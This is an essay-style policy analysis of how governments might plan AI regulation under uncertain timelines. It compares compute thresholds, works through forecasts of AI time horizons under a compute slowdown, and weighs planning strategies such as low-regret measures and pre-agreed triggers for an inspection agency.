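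The choice between the two depends on where the danger comes from. A moving threshold suits dangers from abilities that nobody has seen before, because it covers the models near the frontier, which are the ones to watch. But if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, a moving threshold will within a year or two exempt models that have it.

A fixed threshold eventually fails in that case as well. If algorithms improve threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train will take only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models while missing some that are as capable as those it was meant for. A sensible compromise is to use a low fixed threshold for cheap duties such as reporting, use a moving one for expensive duties such as audits, and test for dangerous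 abilities regardless of training compute.

### How much time a compute slowdown would buy

A planner who expects compute growth to slow may count on having more time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much, using METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as developers add compute for experiments. Since the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional:

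future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

All four are logarithmic rates. If compute growth halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Extending the horizon from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings. That takes 4.3 years if each doubling takes seven months, and 8.6 years if each takes 14.

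Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections as of 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

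Researchers checked the link between compute and time horizon on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, although the gains leveled off for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive.

The forecast depends most on the assumption that computing power, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software without needing more chips. METR's November estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic makes the assumption harder to accept, though faster researchers could still run short of compute for their experiments. If extra AI labor does speed up algorithmic progress, the delay shrinks.

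OpenAI has also since raised its spending plans. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the July plan implies compute growth of about 2.5x a year. In the study's data, compute and time horizon both grew roughly 3.3x a year. The formula then implies that the time horizon doubles about every nine months, a much milder slowdown than halving.

Treating the estimated delay as spare time would be risky. Planners who rely on it lose years of preparation if it doesn't happen, whereas ignoring a real delay only means they prepare too early.

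### Four ways to plan

Suppose a government wants an agency that can inspect large training runs, and building it takes two years. The government thinks that AI dangerous enough to need the agency will arrive in two years (20% chance), five years (50%) or ten years (30%). The table shows when the agency would be ready, assuming the government starts at once if such AI arrives earlier than expected.

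| Plan | AI arrives in 2 years | AI arrives in 5 years | AI arrives in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for the central date | 2 years late | On time | 5 years early |
| Start now | On time | 3 years early | 8 years early |
| Wait for a trigger that gives one year's warning | 1 year late | 1 year late | 1 year late |
| Same trigger, with half the work done in advance | On time | On time | On time |

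**Acting on a central date** gives budgets and hiring plans the date they need and lets departments coordinate around it. It is a good method when being early would do about as much harm as being late. Here it leaves a one-in-five chance of two years without an agency. The plan also needs regular revision because central dates move. The AI Futures Project's have moved by a year or more in both directions since 2025.

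**Preparing for the early tail** means starting now. Compared with aiming for the central date, this avoids two late years if AI arrives early and adds three idle years otherwise. If p is the chance of an early arrival, starting now is worthwhile when a late year is more than 1.5 × (1 − p)/p times as bad as an idle one. If p is 20%, a late year must be more than six times as bad. If AI arrives late, the government will have paid for idle inspectors, and their training may be for a kind of AI that developers no longer build.

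**Choosing measures that do well across scenarios** removes the need to agree on a date. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept only measures that meet five tests. Among other things, a measure must cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research, and it must not significantly slow the use of existing AI or disadvantage more cautious developers or countries. Giving the government more insight into what AI companies are doing meets these tests fairly easily.

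The weakness of this approach is that measures acceptable in every scenario may be too mild for the worst one. Which measures count as acceptable also depends on which scenarios the planner considers. Fist and colleagues include measures to extend the US lead over China, partly to buy time for managing risks. How low-regret these measures are depends a good deal on how soon the planner expects the risks and how China responds.

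**Tying measures to triggers** means deciding now what to do if something measurable happens. It suits expensive measures that a government would not want to take because of a forecast alone. Fist and colleagues propose this for "pacing" AI development. The government would define in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If that point were reached, it would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research.

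A trigger is useful only if it gives at least as much warning as the preparation takes. In the table, one year's warning leaves the agency a year late under every forecast. If the agency does half the work in advance, it can be ready on time without predicting the date. Fist and colleagues similarly think that pacing will be impossible to implement without preparation now.

Data center construction gives some of the longest warnings of large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 40% of rated speed, that site could complete a training run of about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. A regulator could therefore see the capacity for such a run being built well before the run began.

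But a trigger based on compute alone can miss a jump in ability. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it would not have set off a trigger based on the largest run. Ability is more closely tied to the danger, but it is hard to measure well. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic is so wide that measurement error alone could set off a 2x trigger or keep it from firing. Using several triggers, with mild responses to the first and stronger ones if others follow, reduces the harm from both false alarms and missed warnings.

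### Should planners set uncertain forecasts aside?

Some people conclude from errors of this size that long-run forecasts should play no part in policy, and there is plenty of evidence for their view. Cotra's date was too late largely because one input, algorithmic progress, was too low, and SemiAnalysis cut its figure for 2030 by 40% in a single update. Many publishers also profit from the figures they publish. A government that writes a bad forecast into law may be bound by it for years.

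A government that ignores forecasts and makes no allowance for growth in AI compute is still, in effect, forecasting that compute won't grow, which is among the least likely outcomes. The EU's threshold covered a handful of models when lawmakers chose it, and a fixed threshold could keep covering so few only if training runs stopped growing.

A wide range can also be enough to settle a decision. Epoch AI's forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 run from 61 to 528. That is too wide for deciding whether a regulator needs staff to review 60 models or 500, but an office designed to review five would be too small anywhere in the range. The uncertainty doesn't matter if the decision would be the same at both ends. Otherwise, the planner should look for a version of the measure that is easy to expand or reverse.

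The objection is strongest for single dates more than ten years away and for the size of AI's economic effects. In both cases, the range includes nearly every outcome seriously proposed, so it gives little support to a plan that depends on a particular one.

### Does uncertainty itself call for early preparation?

Others argue instead that the less anyone knows about the date, the sooner preparation should start. Climate economists make a similar argument. Christensen and colleagues point out that their wider range of growth rates makes extreme climate outcomes more likely than earlier studies assumed, even if the central forecast is no worse.

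The agency example shows when this holds. If the chance of arrival in two years is 10%, a late year has to be 13.5 times as bad as an idle one before starting now is the better choice, compared with six times as bad if the chance is 20%. So a wider range strengthens the case for starting early, but only because it makes an early arrival more likely. Moving the ten-year case to twenty years would make the date more uncertain but leave the calculation unchanged, because both plans would already have the agency in place. A planner should therefore ask forecasters for the probability of an early date rather than an overall measure of uncertainty.

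Waiting has benefits that this calculation omits. Each year of new data makes it clearer which risks are real, and rules written early may fit badly. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it could impose costs on smaller developers and help the largest ones. That threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use. His objection is a reasonable criticism of the number, but not an argument against training inspectors or requiring the largest companies to report what they build.

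The argument for early preparation can also justify too much. At a 1% chance of early arrival, preparing is worthwhile if facing dangerous AI unprepared would cost more than about 150 times an agency's yearly budget. Many people would put the cost far higher than that, so even a very small probability would justify starting. The same reasoning could support any precaution against any disaster, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Several well-informed forecasters currently put a substantial probability on AI that automates its own research by the end of 2027, so the case for preparing now does not depend on such small probabilities.

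The argument is weaker for measures with larger downsides. An agency that sits idle wastes its budget, but halting AI development would give up the benefits of AI whether or not the danger came. Fist and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want the government to prepare for pacing now, although they are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides.
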